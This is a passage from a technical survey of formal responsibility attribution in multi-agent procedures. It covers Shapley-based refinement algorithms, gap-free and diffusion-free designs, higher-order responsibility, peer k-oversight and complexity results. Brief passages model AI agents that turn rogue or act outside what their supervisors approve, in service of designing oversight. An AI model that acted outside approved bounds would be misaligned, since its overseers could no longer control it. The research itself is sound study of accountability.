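Until the algorithm stops, a block's responsibility can be misleading. Suppose we put factories A and B in one block and C in another. The block {A, B} can save the fish by itself, so C makes no difference, although C has a share of 1/6 when we treat the factories separately. The algorithm does not stop here, because {A, B} makes a difference and has two members. After the algorithm splits this block, C makes a difference too, because A and C can save the fish together.

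The final result is exact. Once the algorithm has stopped, any state s in a block that makes no difference makes no difference itself. Suppose a coalition C succeeds when s is added. If we enlarge C by adding the rest of every block it overlaps, the enlarged coalition succeeds together with the block of s, because extra members do no harm. It also succeeds without that block, because the block makes no difference to any coalition of blocks. For the same reason, it still succeeds after we remove every other block that makes no difference. The remaining blocks are all single states that already belonged to C, so C succeeds without s.

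Conversely, if a block with a single state makes a difference to some coalition of blocks, that state makes a difference to the coalition of all states in those blocks. The algorithm always stops, because every round increases the number of blocks and at worst each state ends up in its own block. The tool can then compute the shares from coalitions of responsible states only, since the other states never change the outcome.

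### The frontier heuristic

The algorithm's speed depends on which states it splits off. Suppose coalition C can win with the help of block B but not without it. The states from which this is true are contested. The frontier consists of the contested states in B that have an arrow to an uncontested state. The algorithm splits off one of these frontier states, because a choice there can lead to a state where the game is already won or lost.

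For safety and reachability objectives, at least one state in the frontier always has a positive share. In the safety case, the opponent can reach a bad state only by leading the run from a contested state to one where the coalition has lost even with B. When C and B play together, the opponent cannot control that contested state, or the coalition would already have lost there. So the state belongs to C or to the frontier. If C gains control of the whole frontier, it can block every such exit and win. Since C fails without the frontier states and succeeds with all of them, adding them one at a time must reach a state whose addition turns failure into success.

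For Büchi objectives, the frontier may be empty, in which case the algorithm splits off any contested state in the block.

Baier and colleagues work through a safety example with 11 states. Starting from one block, the algorithm splits off four states in four rounds and then stops. Two of these states can each prevent the failure alone, and the other two can do so only together. Each of the first two has a 5/12 share of the responsibility, and each of the other two has 1/12. To compute these shares, the tool has to consider only 2⁴ = 16 coalitions of states instead of 2¹¹ = 2,048.

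### What separates fast cases from slow ones

Baier and colleagues tested the algorithm with a 60-second limit, starting from a single block. In the table, "players" are the states or groups that remain after the tool excludes those that clearly have no responsibility.

| Model | States | Players | Responsible players | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.73 s | 0.91 s |
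| Railway station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 25.93 s | 7.65 s |
| Generals | 60 | 38 | 20 | timeout | 0.96 s |
| Large acyclic regions | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | timeout | 1.73 s |
| Large regions, Büchi objective | 999,999 | 857,136 | 4 | timeout | 3.01 s |
| Medical lab, grouped by module | 1,715,201 | 53 | 2 | timeout | 23.14 s |
| Large frontier, reachability | 41 | 39 | 21 | timeout | timeout |
| Large frontier, safety | 41 | 39 | 21 | timeout | timeout |
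| Large frontier, one responsible state | 101 | 100 | 1 | timeout | timeout |

Refinement helps most when few players are responsible, as in the model with 999,002 states, because large blocks can then stay whole. In the dining philosophers model, it adds about 0.2 seconds because all 22 players are responsible and the algorithm has to separate them all before trying the same coalitions as it would without refinement. In the railway station model, refinement excludes only three of the 27 players, but this reduces the number of coalitions by a factor of eight.

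The last three rows are stress tests, which time out. In the first two, half the frontier states have no responsibility. By default, the algorithm picks frontier states at random, so it splits off many of these, and each additional block can double the number of coalitions. The number of responsible players does not explain the timeouts, since these two tests have 21, about as many as the generals, which take less than a second. One variant of the heuristic prioritizes states with many arrows towards winning positions, and another prioritizes those with many arrows towards losing ones. Each variant solves one of the two tests in under 0.3 seconds and times out on the other.

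In the last stress test, the algorithm has to find the one responsible state in a large frontier. It timed out with up to three starting blocks but finished in 66 milliseconds with four and 13 milliseconds with five. With more starting blocks, the algorithm usually has to split off fewer states before it finds the right one. On the generals model, however, more starting blocks increased the running time from about one second to five. Users may therefore have to try several settings, since they cannot tell from a model's size which will work.

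The frontier is essential in practice, because the algorithm timed out on every model when Baier and colleagues had it choose at random from all the contested states in a block instead.

### From a share to a line of code

In the medical lab example, ten centrifuges test samples for infection by measuring how far each sample soaks into a strip in three minutes. A model checker reported that the lab might count more clean samples than there were. The program has hundreds of lines, and its 53 modules and shared actions form about 9 × 10¹⁵ coalitions, far too many to check one by one.

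With grouping and refinement, the tool found that Centrifuge 5 and the scheduler each had a responsibility share of 1/2. The scheduler was responsible because it could have kept all samples away from Centrifuge 5. In that centrifuge's code, Baier and colleagues found that the test for whether three minutes had passed used "≤" instead of "=". The centrifuge could therefore stop too early and report an infected sample as clean. The shares narrowed the search to one module but did not identify the faulty line.

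### Which systems researchers have analysed

Apart from the security protocols checked with Tamarin, most of the systems analysed with these tools are small games, schedulers, voting procedures, railway tracks and communication protocols. None was a working system of AI agents. The network with an attacker and two defenders comes closest, but Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli built that model by hand, based on a simulation environment. In the experiments by Aruta and colleagues, the language model searches for strategies and is not one of the agents being checked.

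*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests programs that run on language models, but it uses "responsibility" in a different sense. Contracts state what each part of a program may do, and the program refuses any call that violates them. The refusal identifies the failed condition, the part of the program responsible and the effect prevented. This shows which part attempted a forbidden call in one execution, but not which agents could have prevented a harmful outcome.

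Answering that with a model checker would require a finite model of what the agents can do and what each action causes. Permission rules could supply the list of actions. But the result would apply to the real agents only if the model also included every relevant effect of those actions, and the checker cannot test whether it does.

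## Whether every bad outcome can have a responsible agent

The designer of a decision procedure may want to ensure that someone will be responsible whenever something goes wrong. A procedure is gap-free if every bad outcome has at least one responsible agent, and diffusion-free if no bad outcome has more than one. Unless stated otherwise, this section uses counterfactual responsibility, which is based on the power to prevent an outcome.

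Both properties are desirable. A gap leaves nobody to answer for the harm. Diffusion lets each responsible agent blame another and may lead each to leave the problem to the others, as bystanders at an accident often do.

### The order of decisions

Jiang and Naumov illustrate both properties with a dance competition. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume. At the opening ceremony, a woman and a man from the team must wear the same colour, so Ann has to match Bob or Charles. They forget to coordinate and turn up in three different colours, so the judges disqualify them. Assuming each person sees all earlier choices, who is responsible depends on the order they chose in.

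| Order of choosing | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all at once | nobody | gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles, each by copying Ann | diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann, by copying either man | one responsible person |

Choosing the order in which agents decide does not always close a responsibility gap. In the clemency case, nobody is responsible if whoever decides first refuses. Choosing an order also cannot remove diffusion that already exists when agents act simultaneously. An agent that can guarantee a good outcome without seeing the others' choices can still do so after seeing some of them, so both polluting factories are responsible in either order.

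### When closing every gap requires a dictator

A dictator is an agent that can guarantee any possible outcome, whatever the others do. If one agent decides alone, there are no responsibility gaps and no diffusion of responsibility, but this defeats the purpose of deciding collectively. Several theorems identify conditions under which no better solution exists.

Braham and van Hees (2018) prove in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of procedures without a dictator, ruling out gaps means allowing fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Under their definition, a person responsible for an outcome must have causally contributed to it and must have had an alternative that was less likely to contribute, but need not have had the power to prevent it.

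In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a hiring vote is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. Alice's supporter is responsible for a social choice theorist getting the job, but not for a man getting it. The reverse is true of Charlie's supporter. The theorem is demanding because Braham and van Hees count any set of possible outcomes as a feature that someone must be responsible for.

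Other results concern votes on several criteria. Suppose a committee of three votes separately on whether a job candidate is good at research, teaching, and administration, and invites her if she wins a majority on each. Each member thinks she fails a different criterion. All three would therefore reject her, but she has two votes on every criterion, so the committee invites her. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that nobody is responsible in such cases. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted "no" on everything, which would have been the best way to prevent the invitation. Their reply assumes that voting against one's own opinion is acceptable.

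In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) accept this assumption and ask which voting rules can still have gaps. They consider groups of at least three in which a lone dissenter can never change the group's answer on a criterion. They prove there are no gaps if a "yes" on a criterion can only help the candidate. The best way to prevent an invitation is then to vote "no" on every criterion, and if everyone had done so, there would have been no invitation.

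Gaps can occur under other rules. Suppose the committee must restart its search whenever its majority answers on the three criteria are all the same. One member votes yes–no–no, another no–yes–no and the third no–no–yes, so the majority answer is "no" on every criterion and the search restarts. If the other members are equally likely to vote either way, a member who casts a mixed vote faces a 3/16 probability of a restart, compared with 7/16 for one who votes the same way on every criterion. All three members therefore minimised the chance of a restart, and none of them is responsible for it.

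If responsibility requires the power to prevent an outcome, gaps are even harder to avoid. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao studied procedures with several rounds, where all agents choose at once in each round. Jiang and Naumov report that Naumov and Tao proved that if everyone sees all earlier choices, the gap-free procedures are exactly the elected dictatorships. In an elected dictatorship, every run reaches a point where some agent is a dictator, though the dictator may differ between runs. With hidden information, the gap-free procedures lie strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship that take account of what agents know.

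The theorem requires a responsible agent for every outcome, good or bad. If the decision is "yes", some agent must have been able to guarantee "no", and vice versa. Two different agents can't have these powers at the same moment, because if both used them, the decision would be both "yes" and "no". This helps explain why one agent ends up with both powers.

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a similar result for diffusion when agents take turns and see all earlier moves. Any diffusion-free procedure of this kind is an elected dictatorship, and with only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start.

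The converse is false, as their model of the US Constitution shows. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. But Congress is a dictator from the start, because it can reject any bill, or pass it and override a veto. (The paper's introduction says that this procedure is not an elected dictatorship, but it meets the paper's own definition.)

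A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator. The theorem does not apply to it because the voters act at the same time. But with three or more voters, no single voter can guarantee a result, so there is always a gap.

### Procedures with only one outcome to avoid

A safety engineer may need a responsible agent only when harm occurs. Someone must then have been able to prevent the harm, but nobody needs the power to cause it. A procedure can therefore be free of responsibility gaps without having a dictator.

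In the order Ann, Bob, Charles, for example, Bob can guarantee a match but not a mismatch, because Charles can still copy Ann. If Ann and Bob both wear red, nobody ever had the power to get the team disqualified, so this run has no dictator and nobody is responsible for the team's success. That would be a gap under Naumov and Tao's theorem, but it doesn't matter if we care only about disqualification.

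Jiang and Naumov point out that many non-trivial procedures of this kind are both gap-free and diffusion-free. However, requiring both properties again implies a dictator. Suppose agents take turns in a finite procedure with both properties, and a run ends in harm. Exactly one agent, a, is responsible, so at some point a could have guaranteed a good outcome. If another agent could later have ruled out harm by its own move, a run in which harm still occurred would have had two responsible agents. So from that point on, only a can make harm impossible. If a always chooses a move that leaves harm possible, the procedure must eventually end in harm, which means a could have guaranteed either outcome.

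Ann has this power in the order Bob, Charles, Ann, because she can copy one of the men or choose a colour that neither is wearing. "Dictator" may sound worse than it is, since here it means only that Ann has the final say on whether the team qualifies. When more is at stake, a designer who wants exactly one responsible agent has to accept that this agent could also have caused the harm alone.

### Responsibility for a group, or for the gap

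Another option is to hold a group responsible when no individual is. When the dancers choose simultaneously, Ann and Bob could together have guaranteed a match, and so could Ann and Charles. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) takes the same approach to moving agents such as vehicles, measuring how much their movements reduce another agent's options. Each individual's score can be zero while the group's is not, for example when two cars block a lane that either would have blocked alone.

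Holding a group responsible does not determine what each member is responsible for, and some groups are not suited to bearing responsibility. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins distinguishes diffuse collectives, collectives with shared goals and collectives that are themselves agents. She also distinguishes causal, moral and forward-looking responsibility. It is more natural to hold the dancers responsible as a group than to do so for three unrelated factories, because the dancers share a goal and could have talked beforehand.

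*Higher-Order Responsibility* instead looks for an individual who is responsible for the gap. An agent has second-order responsibility if nobody could have prevented the harm, but the agent could have guaranteed that any harm would have a responsible agent. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for the absence of both first-order and second-order responsibility, and so on.

Suppose three factories each hold 20 kilograms of pollutant, 15 kilograms kill the fish, and the factories decide in the order A, B, C.

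| What happened | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A and B held back, C dumped | C | first |
| A held back, B dumped | B | second |
| A dumped | A | third |

In the second row, B could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because C might have dumped its pollutant. But if B had held back, C would have been responsible for any deaths. In the third row, A could likewise have ensured that any deaths would have a first-order or second-order responsible agent.

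If n agents each act once, in a fixed order, and the harm was avoidable, someone is always responsible at order n or lower. Because the harm was avoidable, some series of choices would have prevented it. If everyone before the last agent follows that series, the last agent can prevent the harm and has first-order responsibility for failing to do so. So if the earlier agents have followed the series, the next-to-last agent can guarantee that any harm has a responsible agent by following it too. If that agent departs from the series and harm occurs for which nobody has first-order responsibility, that agent has second-order responsibility. The same argument applies to each earlier agent, back to the first, and adds at most one order at each step.

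Higher-order responsibility often matches how institutions work. If a conference reviewer fails to review an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned, the programme chair is responsible for that. It is less clear what third-order responsibility means to a victim. It correctly identifies factory A, but indirectly, through the factory's failure to preserve a chain of accountability. A better reason to blame factory A seems to be that its dumping was enough to kill the fish.

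### Reassigning control

Mohsen and Naumov close gaps by changing who makes which decisions. In their example, three factories stand between three lakes. Factory 1 must dump its pollutant into lake A or B, factory 2 into B or C, and factory 3 into C or A, in that order. Fish die if two factories use the same lake. If factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C, deaths are certain, but no factory was ever able to guarantee that all the fish would live. Putting factories 1 and 2 under one company does not close the gap, but combining factories 2 and 3 does, because their company can always choose the two lakes that factory 1 did not use.

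Mohsen and Naumov also define peer k-oversight, which requires at least k responsible agents for every harmful outcome. With k = 1, the procedure is gap-free. With k = 2 or more, it must have what the earlier papers call diffusion and try to avoid. Mohsen and Naumov value it because each responsible agent could have prevented the harm alone, so the harm occurs only if all of them fail to prevent it. If k agents turn rogue, (k + 1)-oversight still leaves at least one that can prevent the harm.

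Their algorithm decides whether some assignment of decisions to agents achieves k-oversight, and constructs one if it exists. It numbers the points in the procedure by how many wrong moves separate them from certain harm:

1. Points from which harm is certain get the number 0.
2. A point without a number gets 1 if every run from it must reach a point where a single move can lead to certain harm.
3. The algorithm continues in the same way with 2, 3 and so on. Points that never receive a finite number, such as safe endings, get infinity.

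No move lowers the number by more than one, and every decision point has a move that does not lower it. If the procedure starts at a point numbered k or higher, the algorithm gives agent 1 all the decisions at points numbered 1, agent 2 those at points numbered 2, and so on up to k. Any run that ends in harm must pass from k to k − 1, then to k − 2, and eventually to 0. Each agent can block one of these steps, so all k are responsible. If the procedure starts below k, no assignment achieves k-oversight.

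Therefore, k agents are always enough if k-oversight is possible at all. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of decision points and moves, and it also works for procedures that can return to an earlier point.

Whether to aim for one responsible agent or several depends on why harm is likely. Having more responsible agents may make things worse if people neglect a task because they expect others to do it, but it makes harm less likely if agents make mistakes independently. Independent mistakes are the more plausible case for the unreliable AI agents Mohsen and Naumov have in mind. But if all k agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake, and the theorem does not rule that out.

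### Definitions that leave no gap

Some definitions of responsibility rule out gaps. Under the Shapley value, the agents' shares add up to 1 unless the outcome was unavoidable or could not occur, so someone always has a positive share of an avoidable harm. If the three dancers choose at the same time, Ann's share is 2/3, and Bob and Charles have 1/6 each.

This redefines the gap more than it closes it. Ann has the largest share because both coalitions that can guarantee a match include her. But she could not have guaranteed a match alone, and her share would be the same whatever colour she chose. The shares may be a fair way to split a fine among the team, but they don't address the view that people are to blame only for what they could have prevented. When chance plays a part, the shares may not cover the whole outcome, as in Mu and Najib's example of the two cars in the snow.

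Under another definition without gaps, an agent is responsible if it removed the last chance of a good outcome. Exactly one agent does this in every finite run that ends in harm, provided that agents take turns, no move depends on chance, and harm was avoidable at the start. In the lakes example, factory 2 does this when it chooses C after factory 1 has chosen A. But under this definition, an agent can be responsible for harm that it had no power to prevent. Factory 2 could have chosen B, but factory 3 might then have chosen A and killed the fish anyway.

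### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that when people work with sufficiently autonomous AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility among individuals exists. They require the shares of responsibility for every type of outcome to meet four conditions:

- Only agents that causally affect the outcome have a share.
- An agent's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
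- At least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops with at least one person and one AI agent, such as a doctor who reviews an AI system's advice and sends back corrections. It assumes that each AI agent follows a mixture of a human-aligned policy and its own policy, that the loop settles into a single equilibrium, and that agents have some ability to predict an outcome if and only if they can affect it.

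Two numbers measure an AI agent's autonomy. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how much of its beliefs the supervisor's beliefs leave unexplained. Let Λ be the smallest product of these two numbers among the AI agents in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the agents in the loop, and that none of these agents can predict such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has m members, their shares therefore add up to at most m(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 when

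Λ > 1 − 1/m.

The right-hand side is the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three, it is about 0.667. In a hypothetical trading system, Λ is 0.621 and the shares can total at most 1.137, so the conditions can still be met. Raising Λ to 0.7 lowers the maximum to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, better auditing cannot solve this unless it also makes the agents less autonomous.

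The arithmetic is correct, but the conditions conflict even without AI or feedback loops. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting a parked car, and does hit it. Nobody else affected the outcome, so the driver's share must be 1 under the fourth condition but at most 0.01 under the second. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below the horizon, but they assume in the proof that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false here. They base the second condition on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could foresee, but the condition is much stronger than that, since the driver could foresee the accident without thinking it likely.

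The proof above the horizon also has problems. The bound of 1 − Λ limits how much an agent knows about the others' actions, but an agent can predict a common outcome without knowing anything about those actions. A bound in the paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the main argument omits that term. The proof that some outcomes depend only on the loop also overlooks influences from outside the loop. In the paper's hospital example, an AI system outside the loop sends its output to one inside it, so the outside system may affect the outcome and could bear part of the responsibility.

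Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, which all behaved as the theorem predicts. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the model is internally consistent, because the tests used the theorem's own formulas. They suggest that assigning responsibility to coalitions might avoid the impossibility.

Even a repaired theorem would apply only to shares that must add up to 1, not to definitions under which several agents can each be fully responsible, as the two factories are. Courts use a similar rule, joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers.

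## The cost of checking a design for gaps and diffusion

Mechanism design has traditionally aimed at fairness, efficiency and good behaviour by rational agents. In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov proposes a branch of the field that would aim at individual accountability. Its designers would need a way to test a procedure for gaps and diffusion before anyone uses it. As in most of the previous section, an agent is responsible if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

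### When the whole decision tree is listed

If agents take turns and the designer lists every possible course of events as a tree, Shi's algorithm finds all the gaps in polynomial time. For counterfactual responsibility, it works as follows:

1. It labels each ending as good or bad.
2. For each agent, it marks the points from which that agent can guarantee a good ending, working backwards from the endings as in the train game.
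3. For each bad ending, it lists the agents that have a mark somewhere on the path to it.

An empty list means a gap, and a list with two or more agents means diffusion. The running time is proportional to the number of agents times the size of the tree.

Shi's example is the case of Barry Beach, who was serving 100 years for murder in Montana. The governor supported clemency but could not grant it without the approval of a board that opposed it. In December 2014, a bill in the state legislature proposed to let the governor decide alone. In Shi's tree, the legislature moves first. If it passes the bill, the governor decides. If it rejects the bill, the board either refuses clemency or sends the case to the governor.

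Suppose the bad outcome is that Beach stays in prison. The governor is marked at the two points where he makes the final decision, and nobody is marked at any other decision point. He is therefore responsible if he refuses clemency. If the legislature rejects the bill and the board refuses clemency, nobody is responsible, so the procedure has a gap.

To find out who is responsible for the gap, one can relabel the endings so that only those in the gap count as bad, and run the algorithm again. Both the legislature and the board turn out to be responsible, since either could have made sure that the decision reached the governor. Each further order of responsibility takes one more run. (The Montana House passed the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that November.)

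This method works well for a procedure with a few steps, but the tree can be exponentially larger than a formula that describes the same procedure.

### Procedures as Boolean formulas

Jiang and Naumov therefore measure the complexity of checking a procedure in terms of the length of such a formula. Their mechanisms have three parts: a number n of agents, a list vᵢ of Boolean variables for each agent i, and a formula γ, called the deontic constraint, that is true when the outcome is acceptable. Each agent acts once, in order from 1 to n, and sees all earlier choices. An agent with more than two options needs more than one variable. Ann, for instance, needs two variables for her three costumes, and two of the four combinations of values can stand for the same costume.

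The following formula states that agent i could have guaranteed the constraint:

cfᵢ = ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

The truth of cfᵢ depends on the choices of agents 1 to i − 1, who have already acted. For the last agent, no later choices remain, so cfₙ is just ∃vₙ γ. Agent i is responsible exactly when γ is false and cfᵢ is true.

The two properties that a designer wants to check now have short definitions:

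diffusion-free: ∀v₁ … ∀vₙ ( γ ∨ ⋀ { ¬(cfᵢ ∧ cfⱼ) : i ≠ j } )

gap-free: ∀v₁ … ∀vₙ ( γ ∨ cf₁ ∨ … ∨ cfₙ )

Whenever a combination of choices leads to an unacceptable outcome, a gap-free design requires that at least one agent had the power to guarantee γ, and a diffusion-free design requires that no two agents did.

### An example by hand

Suppose a machine needs a spare part. Agents 1 and 2 are clerks who can each order the part, and agent 3 is a mechanic who can then come in to fit it. Each has one variable, which is 1 if the agent does its job. The machine gets repaired if at least one clerk orders the part and the mechanic comes in, so

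γ = (v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ v₃.

Neither clerk can guarantee the repair, because the mechanic might stay at home, so cf₁ and cf₂ are always false. The mechanic can guarantee the repair if a clerk has ordered the part, so cf₃ is equivalent to v₁ ∨ v₂.

| v₁ | v₂ | Mechanic stays at home (v₃ = 0) | Mechanic comes in (v₃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no repair, nobody responsible | no repair, nobody responsible |
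| 0 | 1 | no repair, agent 3 responsible | repair |
| 1 | 0 | no repair, agent 3 responsible | repair |
| 1 | 1 | no repair, agent 3 responsible | repair |

Only agent 3 is ever responsible, so the procedure is diffusion-free. It is not gap-free, because nobody is responsible when v₁ and v₂ are both 0.

Changing the order of decisions does not help. If the mechanic decides first and stays at home, nobody is responsible, because the mechanic could not rely on the clerks. If the mechanic decides between the clerks, there is a gap when the first clerk orders nothing and the mechanic then stays at home. But giving the second clerk's job to the mechanic closes the gap, because the mechanic can then always order and fit the part, and so is responsible whenever the machine stays broken.

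### Counting the quantifiers

The formula cfᵢ has the form "there is … such that for all …", which is the Sigma-2 pattern. The definition of diffusion-free contains cfᵢ only under a negation, which turns it into "for all … there is …". The definition also begins with "for all" quantifiers, which merge with the first block, so the whole formula has the Pi-2 pattern. In the definition of gap-free, cfᵢ is not negated, so the "for all" at the front adds a third block, which puts the problem in Pi-3.

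To prove that a design allows diffusion, one must present a bad combination of choices and an alternative move for each of two agents that would have worked against every reply. To prove that it allows a gap, one must present a bad combination and show that every alternative move by every agent would have failed against some reply. Proving a gap takes one more quantifier alternation because it requires showing that the agents lacked a power, rather than that they had it.

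Jiang and Naumov prove that these bounds are exact, so checking for diffusion is Pi-2-complete and checking for gaps is Pi-3-complete. Both hardness proofs turn a quantified formula into a mechanism that has the desired property exactly when the formula is true.

For diffusion, the proof starts with a formula ∀x ∃y φ, where x and y are lists of variables. Agent 1 chooses x and an extra variable z₁. Agent 2 then chooses y and an extra variable z₂. The constraint is

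γ = (¬φ ∧ z₁) ∨ z₂.

Agent 2 can always guarantee γ by setting z₂ to 1, so it is responsible for every violation. Agent 1 can guarantee γ only if some choice of x makes φ false for every y, which means ∀x ∃y φ is false. In that case, both agents are responsible when z₁ and z₂ are 0. If ∀x ∃y φ is true, agent 1 can never guarantee γ, so the mechanism is diffusion-free.

For gaps, the proof uses three agents and a formula ∀x ∃y ∀z φ. Agent 1 chooses x, agent 2 chooses y and an extra variable t, and agent 3 chooses z. The constraint is γ = φ ∧ t. If the formula is true, agent 2 can respond to any x with a y that makes φ true for every z, and can set t to 1. Agent 2 is then responsible for every violation, so there is no gap. If the formula is false, there is some x for which no y makes φ true for every z. If agent 1 chooses this x and agent 2 sets t to 0, γ is violated and nobody is responsible,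 because no agent could have guaranteed γ. Agent 1 does not control t, agent 2 had no y that guaranteed φ, and t = 0 had already made γ false when agent 3 acted.

Finding gaps is easier with only two agents. The mechanism is gap-free exactly if agent 1 can guarantee γ or agent 2 can satisfy γ after every move by agent 1. Checking the first condition is a Sigma-2 problem and checking the second is a Pi-2 problem, so two queries to a Sigma-2 oracle are enough to decide whether the mechanism has a gap.

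### Why checking both properties is easier than checking for gaps

A designer may want exactly one responsible agent for every bad outcome. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking this requirement is Pi-2-complete, which makes it easier than checking only for the absence of gaps, even though the requirement includes that condition.

Suppose agent i is about to move and could guarantee γ. It is then responsible for any violation that follows, so no gap is possible. To avoid diffusion, no later agent may become responsible as well, so every move available to agent i must settle the outcome. Otherwise, later agents could keep both outcomes possible until the turn of an agent whose every move settles the outcome. That agent would have one move that makes γ certain and another that makes its violation certain. By choosing the second move, it would become responsible together with agent i.

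If agent i could not guarantee γ, it is not responsible for any violation. In that case, the mechanism passes the test if the remaining agents pass it after every move i can make.

Let settledᵢ state that the choices of the agents after i make no difference to γ. This needs only "for all" quantifiers, since it means that any two ways of making those choices give γ the same value. The whole test is then

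bothᵢ = ( cfᵢ ∧ ∀vᵢ settledᵢ ) ∨ ( ¬cfᵢ ∧ ∀vᵢ bothᵢ₊₁ ),

where bothₙ₊₁ is γ. The mechanism has both properties if and only if both₁ is true.

Only the first cfᵢ in this formula does not fit the Pi-2 pattern. It requires that some move by agent i work for all later choices. Because it appears alongside the condition that later choices make no difference, one can replace "for all later choices" with "for some later choices". This leaves a single block of "there is" quantifiers, so the formula belongs to Pi-2. The formula also stays short, because each step contains the next one only once.

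In the spare-part example, both₃ is equivalent to v₁ ∨ v₂. Agent 2 cannot guarantee the repair, so both₂ is ∀v₂ (v₁ ∨ v₂), which is equivalent to v₁. Agent 1 cannot guarantee it either, so both₁ is ∀v₁ v₁, which is false, and the test correctly rejects the procedure.

The Pi-2 hardness proof again uses a formula ∀x ∃y φ. Agent 1 chooses x, agent 2 chooses y and z, and γ = φ ∧ z. Agent 1 is never responsible, because agent 2 can always set z to 0. Agent 2 is responsible for every violation if and only if it can respond to every x with a y that makes φ true.

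If a designer already knows that a procedure is diffusion-free, the easier test is also enough to find any gaps. That test does not help a designer who accepts several responsible agents, as in peer oversight, and wants only to rule out gaps.

### Higher orders of responsibility

A designer may also accept a gap if someone is responsible for it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* studies the problem of deciding whether every bad outcome has a responsible agent when responsibility up to a given order d counts, and proves that it is Pi-(2d + 1)-complete for each fixed d. The ordinary gap problem is the case d = 1, so it is Pi-3-complete, while including second-order responsibility makes the problem Pi-5-complete.

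Let H_d be the claim that the outcome is acceptable or some agent is responsible for it at order d or lower. H₀ is γ, the claim that the outcome is acceptable. An agent is responsible at order d if H_{d−1} is false but the agent had a move that would have made it true whatever later agents did. Each order therefore puts another "there is … for all" in front of the previous formula, so H_d has 2d quantifier blocks. Requiring H_d to hold for every combination of choices adds one more block.

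In the spare-part example, d = 2 is enough. If neither clerk orders the part, each has second-order responsibility, because ordering it would have made the mechanic responsible for any failure. This closes the gap, but the two clerks share responsibility for it, so diffusion can also occur with higher-order responsibility. The three factories with 20 kilograms each needed d = 3. If B and C have only 10 kilograms each, d = 2 is enough, because A has second-order responsibility for every gap.

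The hardness proof uses 2d + 1 agents and a formula ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … ∀x_{2d+1} φ. Agent k chooses xₖ, and each even-numbered agent also chooses an extra variable qₖ. The constraint γ requires φ to be true and every qₖ to be 1. One can think of the even-numbered agents as a team trying to satisfy γ and the odd-numbered agents as a team trying to violate it.

If the formula is true, the team of even-numbered agents has a winning strategy. Since the team has only d members, a backward argument like the one in the previous section shows that every violation has a responsible agent at order d or lower.

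If the formula is false, the odd team has a winning strategy. Suppose it follows this strategy and every even-numbered agent sets its extra variable to 0. There are then d + 1 separate reasons why γ is false, namely the d zeros and the odd team's strategy. A change of move by one agent can remove at most one of these reasons, provided that the odd team adapts its later moves to the change. An agent can have responsibility of order k only if at most k reasons are present, so nobody is responsible at order d or lower. (The published proof keeps all the later moves the same. A single change can then remove two reasons, because the odd team may no longer be following its strategy. Letting the team adapt repairs the proof.)

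For a fixed number of agents, the complexity classes do not keep rising as d grows. With n agents, order n closes every gap if γ is satisfiable, so for d ≥ n the designer only has to solve an ordinary satisfiability problem. If both n and d can grow with the input, the same reduction shows the problem is PSPACE-hard. It is also in PSPACE, because an algorithm can evaluate H_d one combination at a time and reuse its memory.

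### Running the checks with a solver

A solver for quantified Boolean formulas decides whether a formula with alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" is true. To use one, the designer has to move all the quantifiers to the front. Let v be the agents' actual choices. For each agent i, let γᵢ be a copy of γ in which the agents before i choose as in v, agent i makes an alternative move uᵢ, and the later agents make the replies wᵢ. If u and w stand for all these moves and replies, the two checks become

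gap-free: ∀v ∃u ∀w ( γ ∨ γ₁ ∨ … ∨ γₙ )

diffusion-free: ∀v ∀u ∃w ( γ ∨ at most one of γ₁, …, γₙ is true ).

Each check needs n + 1 copies of the constraint. If a check fails, the values of v that make it fail are a bad combination of choices, which shows the designer what to repair. In the spare-part example, the gap check fails for v₁ = v₂ = 0. For order d, this method uses (n + 1)ᵈ copies. With ten agents, that is 121 copies for d = 2 and 1,331 for d = 3.

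If each agent chooses from a short list of moves, an ordinary SAT solver can look for gaps. The Pi-3 hardness proof gives agents lists of variables, and so exponentially many moves, but a factory that either pollutes or refrains has only two. With so few moves, one can show that a gap exists by writing down the bad combination and, for each move of each agent, one series of replies that defeats it. For sixty factories, this takes at most 120 series of replies. Finding a gap is therefore in NP in this case, and checking that there is none is in coNP. This method does not work for diffusion, because one has to show that an agent's alternative move works against every series of replies, and there may still be exponentially many.

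Jiang and Naumov report no experiments with a solver, and *Higher-Order Responsibility* reports none either. Shi gives detailed pseudocode for trees but no running times. The results in these papers therefore do not show how large a procedure a designer could check in practice.

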